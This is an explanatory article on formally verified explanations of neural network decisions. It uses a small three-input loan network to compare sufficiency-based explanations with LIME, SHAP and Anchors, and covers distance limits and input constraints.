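# Formally verified explanations of neural network decisions

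## What it means to prove an explanation

A formally verified explanation of a neural network's decision is a set of input features together with a mathematical proof that, as long as those features keep their values, no allowed change to the other features can alter the decision. A feature is one component of the input, such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income. Research on these explanations is part of explainable AI, the field concerned with showing people why a machine-learning model produced a given output. It uses tools from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of programs and circuits.

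Most explanation methods instead score each feature by its influence on the output, and readers take the highest-scoring features as the reasons. But influence can differ greatly from sufficiency, as a network small enough to check by hand shows.

### A loan network with three inputs

The network takes three numbers between 0 and 1: x1 for income, x2 for repayment record and x3 for a score attached to the applicant's postcode. It computes

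h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x3)

s = h1 + h2 − 0.5

and the lender approves the loan if s is above 0. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with this function, layer after layer, and practical ones contain thousands of such units or many more. Here there are two. The second has no effect, because x3 is never negative. The first stays at 0 until income and repayment record together exceed 1.

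We want to explain the network's decision for an applicant with the top value on every input, (1, 1, 1). Here h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and s = 1.5, so the network approves the loan.

### Scoring features by influence

The simplest influence score is the gradient, the rate at which s changes when one input changes slightly. At (1, 1, 1) it equals 1 for all three features, which makes them look interchangeable.

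*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box. LIME generates variations on the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model with only a few non-zero weights, counting the variations nearest the input most heavily. These weights are the explanation. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts flu, with "sneeze" and "headache" weighted in favour and "no fatigue" against. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind.

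The loan network poses no such problem. Wherever x1 + x2 is at least 1, it is exactly the linear function s = x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5, so a linear fit to nearby samples is perfect and again gives three equal weights. But for an applicant at (0, 0, 1), that formula predicts s = −0.5, a refusal, while the network's actual score is 0.5, an approval. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) raise this complaint against their own method in *Nothing Else Matters*, pointing out that even a locally faithful linear explanation does not indicate where "local" ends.

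SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Reveal the features one at a time and record how much each revelation shifts the model's expected output. The SHAP score of a feature is its average shift over all possible orderings:

φᵢ = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( E[f | S ∪ {i}] − E[f | S] )

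where n is the number of features and E[f | S] is the expected output given the values of the features in S. The scores add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output. Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive scoring method has this property along with two further ones they consider desirable. Exact computation is expensive, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations.

The exact scores for the loan network can be computed by hand if the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With nothing revealed, the expected s is 1/6. Revealing x3 = 1 adds 0.5 at any point in the order. Revealing x1 = 1 adds 1/3 if it comes before x2 and 1/2 if it comes after, which averages to 5/12, and the same holds for x2 with the roles swapped. The scores are therefore about 0.42 for income, 0.42 for repayment record and 0.50 for postcode. Added to the starting 1/6, they give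 1.5, the value of s with all three inputs revealed.

Postcode therefore scores slightly higher. The scores don't show that the postcode value guarantees approval by itself, while the income value does not, since an applicant at (1, 0, 0) has s = −0.5.

Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, gives a more extreme example, a small regression tree (a model that reaches a number through a series of tests) with three features. Once the first feature is set to its given value, the output is 1/2 whatever the other two are. Yet the first feature's exact SHAP score is 0, while the other two, which no longer matter, score −0.0625 and −0.25. Marques-Silva regards this as a defect in the theory of SHAP scores that will mislead people who rely on them. A milder reading is that the score correctly measures something else, the feature's average effect on the expected output. Revealing the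 first feature lowers the expected output in some orderings and raises it in others, and these shifts cancel, even though the feature's value alone fixes the output. On either reading, a SHAP score does not show whether a feature is sufficient for the output.

### Anchors, the nearest heuristic

One popular method does aim at sufficiency. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replace the weights with an if-then rule. A rule A is an anchor for an input x if x satisfies it and if random inputs that also satisfy it nearly always get the same prediction:

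E over z drawn from D(z | A) of [ f(z) = f(x) ] ≥ τ

Here D is a distribution of variations on the input and τ is a threshold, 0.95 in the paper's examples. For a model trained on data from the Lending Club website, one anchor predicting a bad loan was "FICO score ≤ 649", where FICO is an American credit score. For a borrower with a mid-range score, the rule also needed a condition on the size of the loan.

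The algorithm starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, sampling until it has identified the most promising candidate with enough confidence. Because it relies on samples, it cannot establish even the 95% with certainty. It guarantees only that the rule's precision reaches τ with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

Suppose an explanation for the loan network fixes only income, at x1 = 1. If the other features are uniform, the applicant gets the loan whenever x2 + x3 exceeds 0.5, which happens 87.5% of the time. That is too low for an anchor at 0.95. If the samples came instead from a bank's own records, and hardly any high earners there had both a poor repayment record and a low postcode score, the share could easily pass 95%. "Income = 1" would then become an anchor, even though the network is the same and the applicant at (1, 0, 0) still gets a refusal.

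The missing 5% may not matter much to a user who wants a quick rule of thumb. However, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that anchors with precision strictly between 0 and 1 are fully uninformative about the class of all decision trees of arbitrary depth with outputs between −1 and 1, because a tree can behave in any way and still have the stated precision. An anchor with precision exactly 1 is informative because it marks out a region where the classification is known. The theorem depends on the class being so rich, and the paper notes that imperfect anchors can be informative about more restricted classes. Large neural networks are also a rich class, which is a reason to take the result seriously for them.

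### Sufficient, minimal, minimum, contrastive

Verified explanations must have precision 1, and they use a perturbation domain D instead of a probability distribution. D is the set of alternative inputs over which the guarantee must hold. For the loan network, D contains every combination of values between 0 and 1. The input to explain is v, and N(x) is the network's decision on an input x. Fixed features keep the value they have in v, and free features may take any value that D allows.

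A set of features S is sufficient if fixing it leaves only one possible decision:

for all x in D: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) → N(x) = N(v)

The set of all features always passes this test, which is true and useless. So the interest lies in small sets. A minimal explanation is a sufficient set from which no single feature can go:

S is sufficient, and for every i in S, S \ {i} is not sufficient

The literature also calls a minimal sufficient set of features a subset-minimal abductive explanation, or AXp. To check that a sufficient set is minimal, it is enough to test removing each feature on its own. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so if any smaller subset were sufficient, at least one of the sets with a single feature removed would be too. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) identifies this observation as the core of the algorithms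 for computing explanations.

A minimum explanation, also called cardinality-minimal, is a sufficient set with the fewest features possible:

S is sufficient, and |S| ≤ |S′| for every sufficient set S′

Three features give only eight sets to check. For each set, the free features should take the values that hurt the applicant most, which are always 0 because s never falls when an input rises.

| Fixed at 1 | Lowest possible s | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
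|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | no | |
| x1 | −0.5 | no | |
| x2 | −0.5 | no | |
| x3 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| x1, x2 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| x1, x3 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| x2, x3 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1.5 | yes | no |

Fixing x3 makes h2 equal to 1, and h1 cannot be negative, so s is at least 0.5. Fixing x1 and x2 makes h1 equal to 1, so s is again at least 0.5. If only one of x1 and x2 is fixed, the other features can make both h1 and h2 equal to 0. Every other sufficient set contains x3 and at least one unnecessary feature. Therefore {x3} and {x1, x2} are the only minimal explanations, and {x3} is the minimum one.

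Both are correct, but they would give a loan officer different impressions. {x1, x2} shows that a good income and a good repayment record were enough to secure the loan, which sounds like sensible lending, while {x3} shows that the postcode would have been enough even for an applicant with neither. Proving that one set is sufficient does not establish which other sufficient sets exist.

The reverse question is what it would take to change the decision. A set of features C is contrastive if changing those features alone can do it:

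there is an x in D with xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in C, and N(x) ≠ N(v)

A set of features C is contrastive exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient. Marques-Silva describes abductive explanations as answers to "Why?" and contrastive ones as answers to "Why not?". For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), the smallest contrastive sets are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. Lowering income and postcode to 0, for example, gives s = −0.5. No single feature is contrastive. Although the postcode score alone can guarantee approval, lowering it alone cannot reverse the decision, because income and repayment record together are also sufficient.

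### What a verifier contributes

The hand calculation worked because the worst case was obvious. In a larger network, raising one input can raise some units' values and lower others', and each ReLU may be on or off, so the number of on-off patterns can double with every unit. Testing individual inputs does not help much either, since a million approvals do not rule out a refusal on an untested input.

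A neural network verifier is a program that answers such questions by reasoning about the network's arithmetic. The user supplies the network, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the output, and the verifier determines whether any input meets both. To test {x3}, the user asks whether some input with x3 = 1, and x1 and x2 anywhere between 0 and 1, gives s ≤ 0. The verifier returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable), which means that no such counterexample exists and proves that {x3} is sufficient. The same query with only x1 fixed returns SAT, usually with a counterexample such as (1, 0, 0).

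An UNSAT answer is a proof only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true. A complete verifier always reaches an answer, given enough time. Completeness matters mostly for minimality, because showing that a feature must stay in the explanation requires a real counterexample, and a verifier that stops without an answer has not found one. Reaching an answer can take very long, since the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

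### Where the idea came from

The underlying concept is decades older than its use on neural networks. In Boolean logic, an implicant of a formula is a combination of variable values that makes the formula true whatever the remaining variables are, and a prime implicant is one that would lose this guarantee if any value were removed. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) lists earlier uses in simplifying circuits, diagnosing faulty systems and finding the smallest combinations of events that could make a system fail. If the formula is "the network approves the loan", a minimal explanation is a prime implicant that is also true of the actual input, a requirement that *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) spells out. For example, "postcode = 1" cannot explain the decision for an applicant whose postcode score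 is 0.3.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, brought prime implicants to machine-learned classifiers. They worked with Bayesian networks, which compute the probability of a class from observed features, and called a prime implicant used this way a PI-explanation. In their example of a university admissions classifier with four yes-or-no features, a student with all four in her favour has three PI-explanations: work experience and a good GPA; work experience, a first application and a passed entrance exam; or a first application, a passed exam and a good GPA. PI-explanations can be numerous and long. A classifier that predicted a US congressman's party from 16 votes had 30 of them for a single Republican, and the shortest used nine votes. Shih and colleagues also described an anchor, the kind of explanation produced by Anchors,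 as a probabilistic extension of a PI-explanation.

Their method first compiles the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart from which a program can read off prime implicants efficiently, but the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) avoided the compilation by writing the model as a set of constraints and having a solver check one candidate set at a time. This works for any model that can be written as constraints the solver can handle. They demonstrated it on ReLU networks, though only small ones.

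The word "abductive" also comes from their title, and it is a little odd for a deductive guarantee. Abduction, a term that goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce, is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it. Someone who sees a wet street and concludes that it rained is reasoning abductively, and may be wrong, since a street-cleaning truck could also have wet it. Logicians later made this pattern precise. Given a background theory, a set of hypotheses and an observation, an explanation is a subset of the hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation.

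Ignatiev and colleagues treat the network as the theory, the applicant's feature values ("income = 1" and so on) as the hypotheses, and the decision as the observation. Consistency is guaranteed because the actual applicant satisfies all the hypotheses at once. The usual uncertainty of abduction is also absent, since the income value is known from the application and doesn't have to be guessed. The search still runs backwards, from the decision to conditions that would account for it, but it only has to check whether the decision follows from each candidate.

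## Choosing how far the other features may move

In the loan example, {x3} is sufficient even when income and repayment record may take any value between 0 and 1. A weaker guarantee would cover only applicants whose other values are close to the original applicant's, for instance within 0.2. The two guarantees can identify different features as sufficient for the same network. Anyone who wants a verified explanation therefore has to choose the perturbation domain first.

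### Restricting the distance

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define explanations that hold within a chosen distance ε of the input v. A set S is sufficient within ε if

for all x in F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, and ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε) → N(x) = N(v)

F is the feature space, the set of all inputs the network accepts. The perturbation domain is the part of F within distance ε of v. A distance-restricted explanation is a minimal set of features that is sufficient within this domain.

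The subscript p specifies the norm used to measure distance. For p of 1 or more, ‖x − v‖ₚ = (Σ |xᵢ − vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). With p = 1, this is the sum of all the changes, so the changes to the free features can total at most ε. With p = 2, it is straight-line distance. As p goes to infinity, it becomes the l∞ norm, the largest change in any one feature, so each free feature can change by up to ε regardless of the others. Verifiers handle l∞ easily because it sets a lower and an upper bound on each feature. The l0 norm counts the features that differ, regardless of how much. Under l0, a radius equal to the number of features rules nothing out, so unrestricted explanations are a special case of the definition.

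The term "abductive explanation" can mislead because early papers used it for unrestricted explanations, while *FAME* (2026) uses it for distance-restricted ones.

### Why a robustness verifier can do the work

An adversarial example is an input within distance ε of v that gets a different decision from v. If there are none, the network is ε-robust at v. Small changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, so many groups have built verifiers that either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists.

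These tools can also test explanations, as negating the definition shows. S fails to be sufficient within ε exactly when

there is an x in F with xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε and N(x) ≠ N(v)

Such an x is an adversarial example that agrees with v on every feature in S, so the user can test S by running a robustness verifier with those features held constant. Huang and Marques-Silva require the verifier to support fixed features, to report only genuine adversarial examples, and to report one whenever one exists. If the verifier runs out of time, it is safe to keep the feature being tested fixed, because the final set will still be sufficient, though it may not be minimal.

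This argument does not depend on how the tool works or on the model being a neural network. Earlier methods could explain networks with about 20 ReLU units. With the verifier Marabou, Huang and Marques-Silva explained decisions of 45 aircraft collision avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units, at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. The larger radius took longer because it leaves more space to search. Part of the improvement over earlier methods comes from answering an easier question. Marques-Silva describes this as a trade in which explanations lose global validity in exchange for a local definition that existing tools can compute.

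### The loan network at different distances

Take the applicant at (1, 1, 1) and the l∞ norm. No input can exceed 1, so each free feature ranges from 1 − ε to 1, and the worst case for the applicant is 1 − ε on every free feature. With all three features free and ε no more than 0.5, the lowest score is

s = (1 − 2ε) + (1 − ε) − 0.5 = 1.5 − 3ε

This stays above 0 until ε reaches 0.5. At smaller distances the network approves everyone in the ball, so no feature needs to stay fixed and the only minimal explanation is the empty set. At ε = 0.5 the applicant (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) scores exactly 0, so the network refuses them.

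With income fixed at 1 and the other two features free, the lowest score is

s = (1 − ε) + (1 − ε) − 0.5 = 1.5 − 2ε

This stays above 0 until ε reaches 0.75. The same holds for the repayment record, since x1 and x2 play identical roles. Fixing the postcode score keeps s at 0.5 or more at any distance.

| ε (l∞ norm) | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | the empty set |
| from 0.5 to just below 0.75 | {x1}, {x2}, {x3} |
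| from 0.75 up | {x3}, {x1, x2} |

An explanation means almost nothing unless its ε is stated. At ε = 0.6, a lender could correctly report income as a minimal explanation of the approval, and also as a minimum one. The same report would be false at ε = 0.8, and at ε = 0.4 it would include a feature that doesn't need to be fixed.

The norm must be stated along with the distance. Under l1, a refusal requires the features to fall by 1.5 in total, and the repayment record and postcode score can together fall by that much without any change in income. So the explanation is empty below ε = 1.5, and from 1.5 upward the minimal explanations are {x3} and {x1, x2}. Income alone is not a minimal explanation at any distance.

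In *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove that a set that is sufficient at one distance is sufficient at every smaller distance, since a smaller ball cannot contain new counterexamples. The minimum explanation therefore never gets smaller as ε increases. A set that is minimal at one distance may not be minimal at a smaller one. For example, {x1, x2} is minimal at 0.8 but not at 0.6, where either feature alone is sufficient. The number of minimal explanations can rise or fall as ε grows. Huang and Marques-Silva state that it never falls, but it drops from three to two in the loan network and from two to one in an example in the paper by Izza and colleagues.

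### What happens to explanations of images

In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) present VeriX, a system that computes distance-restricted explanations for image networks. One of their test sets is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They express ε as a percentage of a pixel's full range from black to white. For an image of a "0", they started at ε = 100%, where a free pixel may take any shade, and then lowered ε. Some pixels were free even at 100%. More became free at 10% and again at 5%, but others still had to stay fixed. At 1% every pixel was free, because the network is robust to changes that small.

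Wu and colleagues coloured each pixel according to the ε at which it became free, and the shape of the "0" is roughly visible. The map shows many values of ε at once, so users can pick the one that suits their application. Wu and colleagues also treat the colours as a guide to how sensitive each pixel is, which is riskier. Suppose a search on the loan network at ε = 1 returns {x1, x2} and leaves the postcode score free. At 0.6 the search can free the repayment record too, and at 0.4 it can free everything. The map would then mark postcode as the least sensitive feature, although fixing postcode alone guarantees the loan however far the other features move. If the search had returned {x3} at the start, the map would have marked postcode as the most sensitive. The map follows one chain of explanations among several, and the order in which the algorithm tries the features determines which one.

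Averages over many images show how steep the effect of ε can be. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives these figures for its own method on MNIST:

| ε | Mean explanation size (pixels) | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 87.5 | 62.6 |
| 0.009 | 119.0 | 81.9 |
| 0.010 | 153.2 | 94.9 |
| 0.011 | 187.0 | 101.9 |
| 0.012 | 219.5 | 110.1 |

Raising ε by 50% makes the average explanation two and a half times as large. Explanation size also varies widely between images. At ε = 0.008, the standard deviation is 113.8 pixels, which is larger than the mean.

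*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies networks that add up a separate contribution from each feature. On tables of personal and financial data, explanation size and running time again generally rose with ε. At ε = 0.01, two credit datasets yielded too few non-trivial explanations for proper averages, presumably because the networks were already robust at most inputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to models in which features can interact, and finds that most inputs remain easy as ε grows, while a few hard ones account for the longest running times.

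### Neighbouring words instead of a radius

A word cannot change by 5%, so text needs another notion of distance. Language networks turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) defines its domains over these embeddings. The networks in the paper classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative, and each word counts as one feature.

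They first consider a ball of radius ε around each free word's embedding. At ε = 0.1, the smallest explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" is already the whole review. Running time also increases with ε. In a set of trials with ε-balls, one of their two algorithms took about 8 seconds on average at ε = 0.01 and more than 2,500 at ε = 0.1. It is also hard to tell which words lie within a radius of 0.1.

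For most experiments they therefore used the k nearest words. The method finds the k words closest to a free word, takes the smallest axis-aligned box that contains their embeddings, and lets the free word's embedding range over that box. A proof then covers every replacement of the free words with these neighbours, in any combination. La Malfa and colleagues found k easier to interpret and tune than ε, and verification was faster with k.

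Wu and colleagues describe these domains as discrete, but the box is continuous, and most points in it correspond to no word. The proof therefore covers more inputs than it needs to, so the verifier may find a counterexample that no sentence could produce. A word then stays in the explanation for no practical reason.

The choice of neighbours also matters, because the embeddings are trained on the sentiment task itself, which pulls words of similar sentiment together. The nearest neighbours of "hilarious" are therefore likely to be other words of praise, and a small k mainly tests whether the classification stays the same when one word of praise replaces another. The paper's examples use values of k from 8 to 375.

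La Malfa and colleagues also use these domains to look for bias. A decision counts as biased if changing only protected words, such as people's names, within the domain can alter it. With k = 375, every explanation for one review that named an actress and a director had to include a proper name. For a review of an Austin Powers film, k = 27 was enough to reveal a bias. The result depends on the domain, so finding no bias at k = 10 would not rule it out at k = 375.

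### Broad guarantees or short explanations

The argument against unrestricted domains is that explanations must then often include every feature. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three real-valued features, where the classifier outputs 1 if 0 < x1 < 2 and 4x1 ≥ x2 + x3. For the input (1, 1, 1), the only unrestricted explanation consists of all three features, since x2 or x3 could otherwise grow until the second condition fails. If the input may move only within l1 distance 1, {x1} is enough. La Malfa and colleagues expect the same problem with text, where allowing any embedding for the free words would usually make the whole text the explanation. Wu and colleagues add that covering every possible input is neither necessary nor realistic.

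An unrestricted explanation, by contrast, is a rule that also applies to other people. "Postcode score = 1" guarantees approval for every applicant with that score. "Income = 1" at ε = 0.6 guarantees approval only for applicants with that income whose repayment record and postcode score are both at least 0.4, so the full rule has three conditions although the explanation lists one feature. In VeriX's MNIST experiments at ε = 5%, the average explanation has about 181 pixels, and each of the other 600 or so may move by only 5% of its range. Leaving out those conditions accounts for much of the explanation's brevity. As ε shrinks further, the rule approaches a description of the input itself, until the explanation is empty and the guarantee is just local robustness. Wu and colleagues regard an empty explanation as a sign that ε should be larger.

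Still, a guarantee over a small domain can be hard to meet. La Malfa and colleagues tested explanations from Anchors, a sampling method that looks for rules with high precision. For one type of network, the anchors had an average precision of 0.996 on film reviews and 0.975 on tweets, but only 12.5% and 7.5% of them were sufficient when the free words could range over boxes with k = 15. For a second type, with k = 25, 0% and 5.4% were sufficient. They had expected more of the anchors to be sufficient, because the boxes are small compared with the range of texts that Anchors samples from. They acknowledge that Anchors is not designed to give such guarantees, and some failures may involve points in the box that match no word. Their method can also repair an anchor by adding the fewest words that make it sufficient.

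Izza and colleagues describe a distance-restricted explanation as a minimal reason for the model not to have an adversarial example. Such an explanation is useful to an engineer who worries about sensor noise or tampering. A loan auditor usually wants to know which facts secured the loan, and "income" at ε = 0.6 is a poor answer because it is guaranteed only for applicants with a tolerable repayment record and postcode score. When a model has a few features with natural limits, letting the other features vary over their whole range seems the better default, perhaps with impossible combinations excluded. For images and text, some restriction on distance is often needed to get an explanation shorter than the input.

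### Choosing and reporting ε

According to Huang and Marques-Silva, the choice of ε depends on how much the explanation should cover, or on how robust the user wants the decision to be. It helps if ε corresponds to a change that someone can describe. Wu and colleagues set ε to 5% for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a wing camera, and related it to modest changes in brightness, such as those caused by weather. A lender could use the typical error in a credit record, or the largest difference between two applicants it would want to treat alike.

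The right limit will rarely be the same for all features, so the user should rescale the features first or give each its own limit. A categorical feature, such as type of employment, has no nearby values, so when it is free to change it should range over all its categories. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) warns that when networks are trained to produce their own explanations, a larger ε in training can lower accuracy, enlarge the explanations or make them less faithful.

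The same ε can also require fixing more features for some inputs than for others. An applicant at (0.75, 0.75, 0.5) has s = 0.5, and under the l∞ norm the approval stops being robust at ε = 1/6. At ε = 0.2 this applicant needs one fixed feature, while the applicant at (1, 1, 1) needs none. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that any classifier with real-valued features and more than one possible output has inputs on the boundary between two decisions, where the explanation contains at least one feature however small ε is.

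Izza and Marques-Silva also ask how to find the distances at which explanations change. For a given set, the user can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1, because a set that is sufficient at one distance is sufficient at all smaller ones. For {x1} in the loan network, the verifier returns UNSAT at 0.5, SAT at 0.75 and UNSAT at 0.625, and ten queries locate the threshold to within 0.001. The lender could then report that the approval holds under any changes smaller than 0.5, that fixing income or repayment record raises this limit to 0.75, and that fixing the postcode score removes it.

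An image with hundreds of pixels has too many sets of pixels for such a complete account. Results at several values of ε are a reasonable substitute, as long as the norm and the scaling of the features are reported with them. Average explanation sizes should be reported with the share of inputs whose explanations are empty, since each empty explanation counts as 0 and can make the average explanation look more concise than it is.

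## Excluding impossible and unrealistic inputs

A distance limit excludes inputs that differ too much from the original. Even a tight limit can allow impossible inputs, and it may exclude many real applicants. The user can instead exclude inputs that never occur, regardless of their distance from the original.

*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) describes a classifier with two yes-or-no features, being a woman and being pregnant, which outputs 1 if either is true. It outputs 0 for a man who is not pregnant. Without any constraint, the only minimal explanation of that 0 contains both features, because a pregnant man would get a 1. The paper assumes that only women can be pregnant, so the explanation includes "not pregnant" only to rule out an impossible input.

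Images have the same problem on a larger scale. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) considers a classifier that separates images of "0" from images of "1". When some pixels are free, they can form part of a cat or some other digit, and the classifier may then switch to "1". The explanation has to fix more pixels to prevent this, even if fewer would have been enough for every real image of a "0" or "1". Inputs unlike the data a model is meant for are called out-of-distribution.

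### Adding a rule to the definition

Let φ(x) be true when the input x obeys the known rules. A set of features S is sufficient under φ if

for all x in D: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, and φ(x)) → N(x) = N(v)

The verifier now looks for an input that agrees with v on S, obeys the rules and gets a different decision.

Suppose that the postcode score in the loan network is never below income, so φ is x3 ≥ x1. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), fixing income at 1 forces the postcode score to be 1, which is enough for approval. The old counterexample, (1, 0, 0), violates φ. So {x1} is sufficient alone, and {x1, x2} is no longer minimal. The minimal explanations are {x1} and {x3}. The repayment record alone is still not enough, because the network rejects (0, 1, 0), which satisfies φ.

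Gorji and Rubin prove in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* that using constraints to exclude inputs never makes explanations longer. Excluding inputs cannot create a counterexample to an explanation, so every explanation that is minimal without the constraints contains one that is minimal with them.

This depends on treating impossible inputs as irrelevant. If they counted as refusals instead, an explanation would also have to guarantee that the input is possible. In the loan network, neither {x1} nor {x1, x2} would then be an explanation, because an input with a low postcode score would break the rule and so count as a refusal.

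Gorji and Rubin use a decision tree that predicts outcomes after head injury to show how large the difference can be. The data use one-hot encoding, which represents a categorical variable such as age band as several yes-or-no inputs, exactly one of which is 1. For one patient, the explanation without constraints has four conditions: a motor response, a pupil reaction and the absence of two age bands. With the one-hot rule, a three-condition explanation also works, because the patient's own age band rules out the other two and can replace them. If impossible inputs count as negative, the only explanation lists every variable.

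The rules can instead make minimal contrastive sets larger. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) proves that every minimal contrastive set under the rules contains one found without them. In one of its examples, a model predicts a low income for a separated man whose relationship status is "not in family". Changing his marital status to "married" flips the prediction, but a rule derived from the data forbids that combination, so both features must change. The loan network's rule removes {x2, x3} and leaves {x1, x3} as the only minimal contrastive set.

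### Explaining a decision or implying its cause

Income probably does not explain the approval at (1, 1, 1). If the repayment record falls to 0, h1 is 0 and income adds nothing to the score. The proof for {x1} still works, but only because income implies a good postcode score, which is enough to secure the loan.

Using known constraints on the inputs can also produce explanations that few people would accept, as an example from Yu and colleagues shows. A classifier outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs are 1, and whenever the third input is 0, the other two are known to be 1. If the inputs are 1, 1 and 0, the 0 is a minimal explanation of the output because it guarantees that the other two inputs are 1. In a majority vote, this would mean giving the third voter's "no" as the reason the motion passed.

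Gorji and Rubin found something similar with tic-tac-toe, using a decision tree that predicts whether crosses won. For a board with three crosses in the top row, there were 8 explanations without constraints and 46 with the constraints that players alternate and crosses go first. One of the 46 fixes three empty squares and a nought in a corner, none of them in the top row. With those squares fixed, noughts can't have completed a line and the board isn't full, so if the game is over, crosses must have won.

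These results follow from Gorji and Rubin's deliberate requirement that explanations depend only on the classifier's outputs for possible inputs. If income and postcode score were always equal, a network that used only income and one that used only postcode score could give every possible applicant the same decision. The two networks would then have identical explanations.

Whether this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the rule holds, {x1} correctly identifies a group of applicants who all get the loan. But an auditor who suspects that the lender relies on postcode would learn more by running the same query without the rule. That query returns (1, 0, 0), which exposes the dependence on postcode.

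Yu and colleagues do this systematically with an algorithm that takes an explanation, removes the rules one at a time, and restores a rule only if the explanation fails without it. The remaining rules are a minimal set on which the explanation depends. For {x1} this set contains only x3 ≥ x1, and for {x3} it is empty. A lender should report an explanation together with its rules, for example "income, given that the postcode score is never below income".

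### Preferring explanations that cover more inputs

Cooper and Amgoud would discard {x1}. They define the coverage of a set of fixed values as all possible inputs that share those values. A sufficient set counts as a coverage-based explanation only if no other sufficient set covers all the same inputs and more. Under the rule, all applicants with the top income also have the top postcode score. "Postcode score = 1" covers everyone that "income = 1" covers, as well as people on lower incomes, so {x3} displaces {x1}. Likewise, for a pregnant woman in the earlier example, "woman" displaces "pregnant".

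Using coverage-based explanations can sharply reduce the number of explanations. For example, consider a classifier that has eleven yes-or-no features and outputs the value of the last one, with a rule that the last is 1 exactly when at least five of the others are. If all eleven are 1, any five of the first ten form a minimal explanation, so there are 252 explanations of this kind. The last feature alone covers every input that any of these explanations covers, and it is the only coverage-based explanation.

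Cooper and Amgoud call the other 252 superfluous because the classifier uses only the last feature, but coverage can't establish that it does. A classifier that counts only the first ten features would give the same output as theirs on every possible input, so coverage would again select the last feature, even though this classifier ignores it. Coverage finds the most general condition that guarantees the decision. In the loan network, that condition happens to involve the feature the network uses.

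Ties are another difficulty. If postcode score and income were always equal, {x1} and {x3} would cover the same applicants. Cooper and Amgoud's definition of "preferred" explanations keeps just one from any such group but doesn't specify which.

Accounting for coverage also takes more computation. Testing whether a set is sufficient is co-NP-complete, so a single counterexample is enough to show that a set is not sufficient. Testing whether any other sufficient set has greater coverage is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe to be harder, since each other set needs its own proof of sufficiency.

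Cooper and Amgoud's faster alternative is to check only the rows of a dataset, as if no other input were possible. With m rows and n features, finding a minimal explanation then takes time at most proportional to mn², even for a black-box model. But the explanations can contradict one another on new inputs. For example, if "milks its young" explains why a mouse is a mammal and "lays eggs" explains why an eagle is not, the two explanations contradict each other for a platypus, which does both.

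### Learning the rules from data

Some constraints on inputs are easy to write down, such as Marques-Silva's example that an elephant can't have wings but a bat can. In most applications, though, nobody has a list of the constraints, and he considers finding them the major difficulty.

Yu and colleagues extract constraints on the inputs from the training data. Their program drops the model's target column, then searches for short if-then rules that predict each remaining feature from the others without a single exception in the data, such as "if relationship = husband, then status = married". The same constraint can often be written as several rules, so the program blocks duplicates. Rules with more than five conditions, counting the conclusion as one, rarely helped, and the main experiments left them out.

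They tested three types of model on 62 versions of 24 public datasets. A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules, boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and a binarized neural network restricts its weights and activations to two values. For each test input, they computed the smallest explanations with and without the learned rules. The average sizes on four of the datasets were:

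| Dataset | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (census data) | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| compas (reoffending) | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
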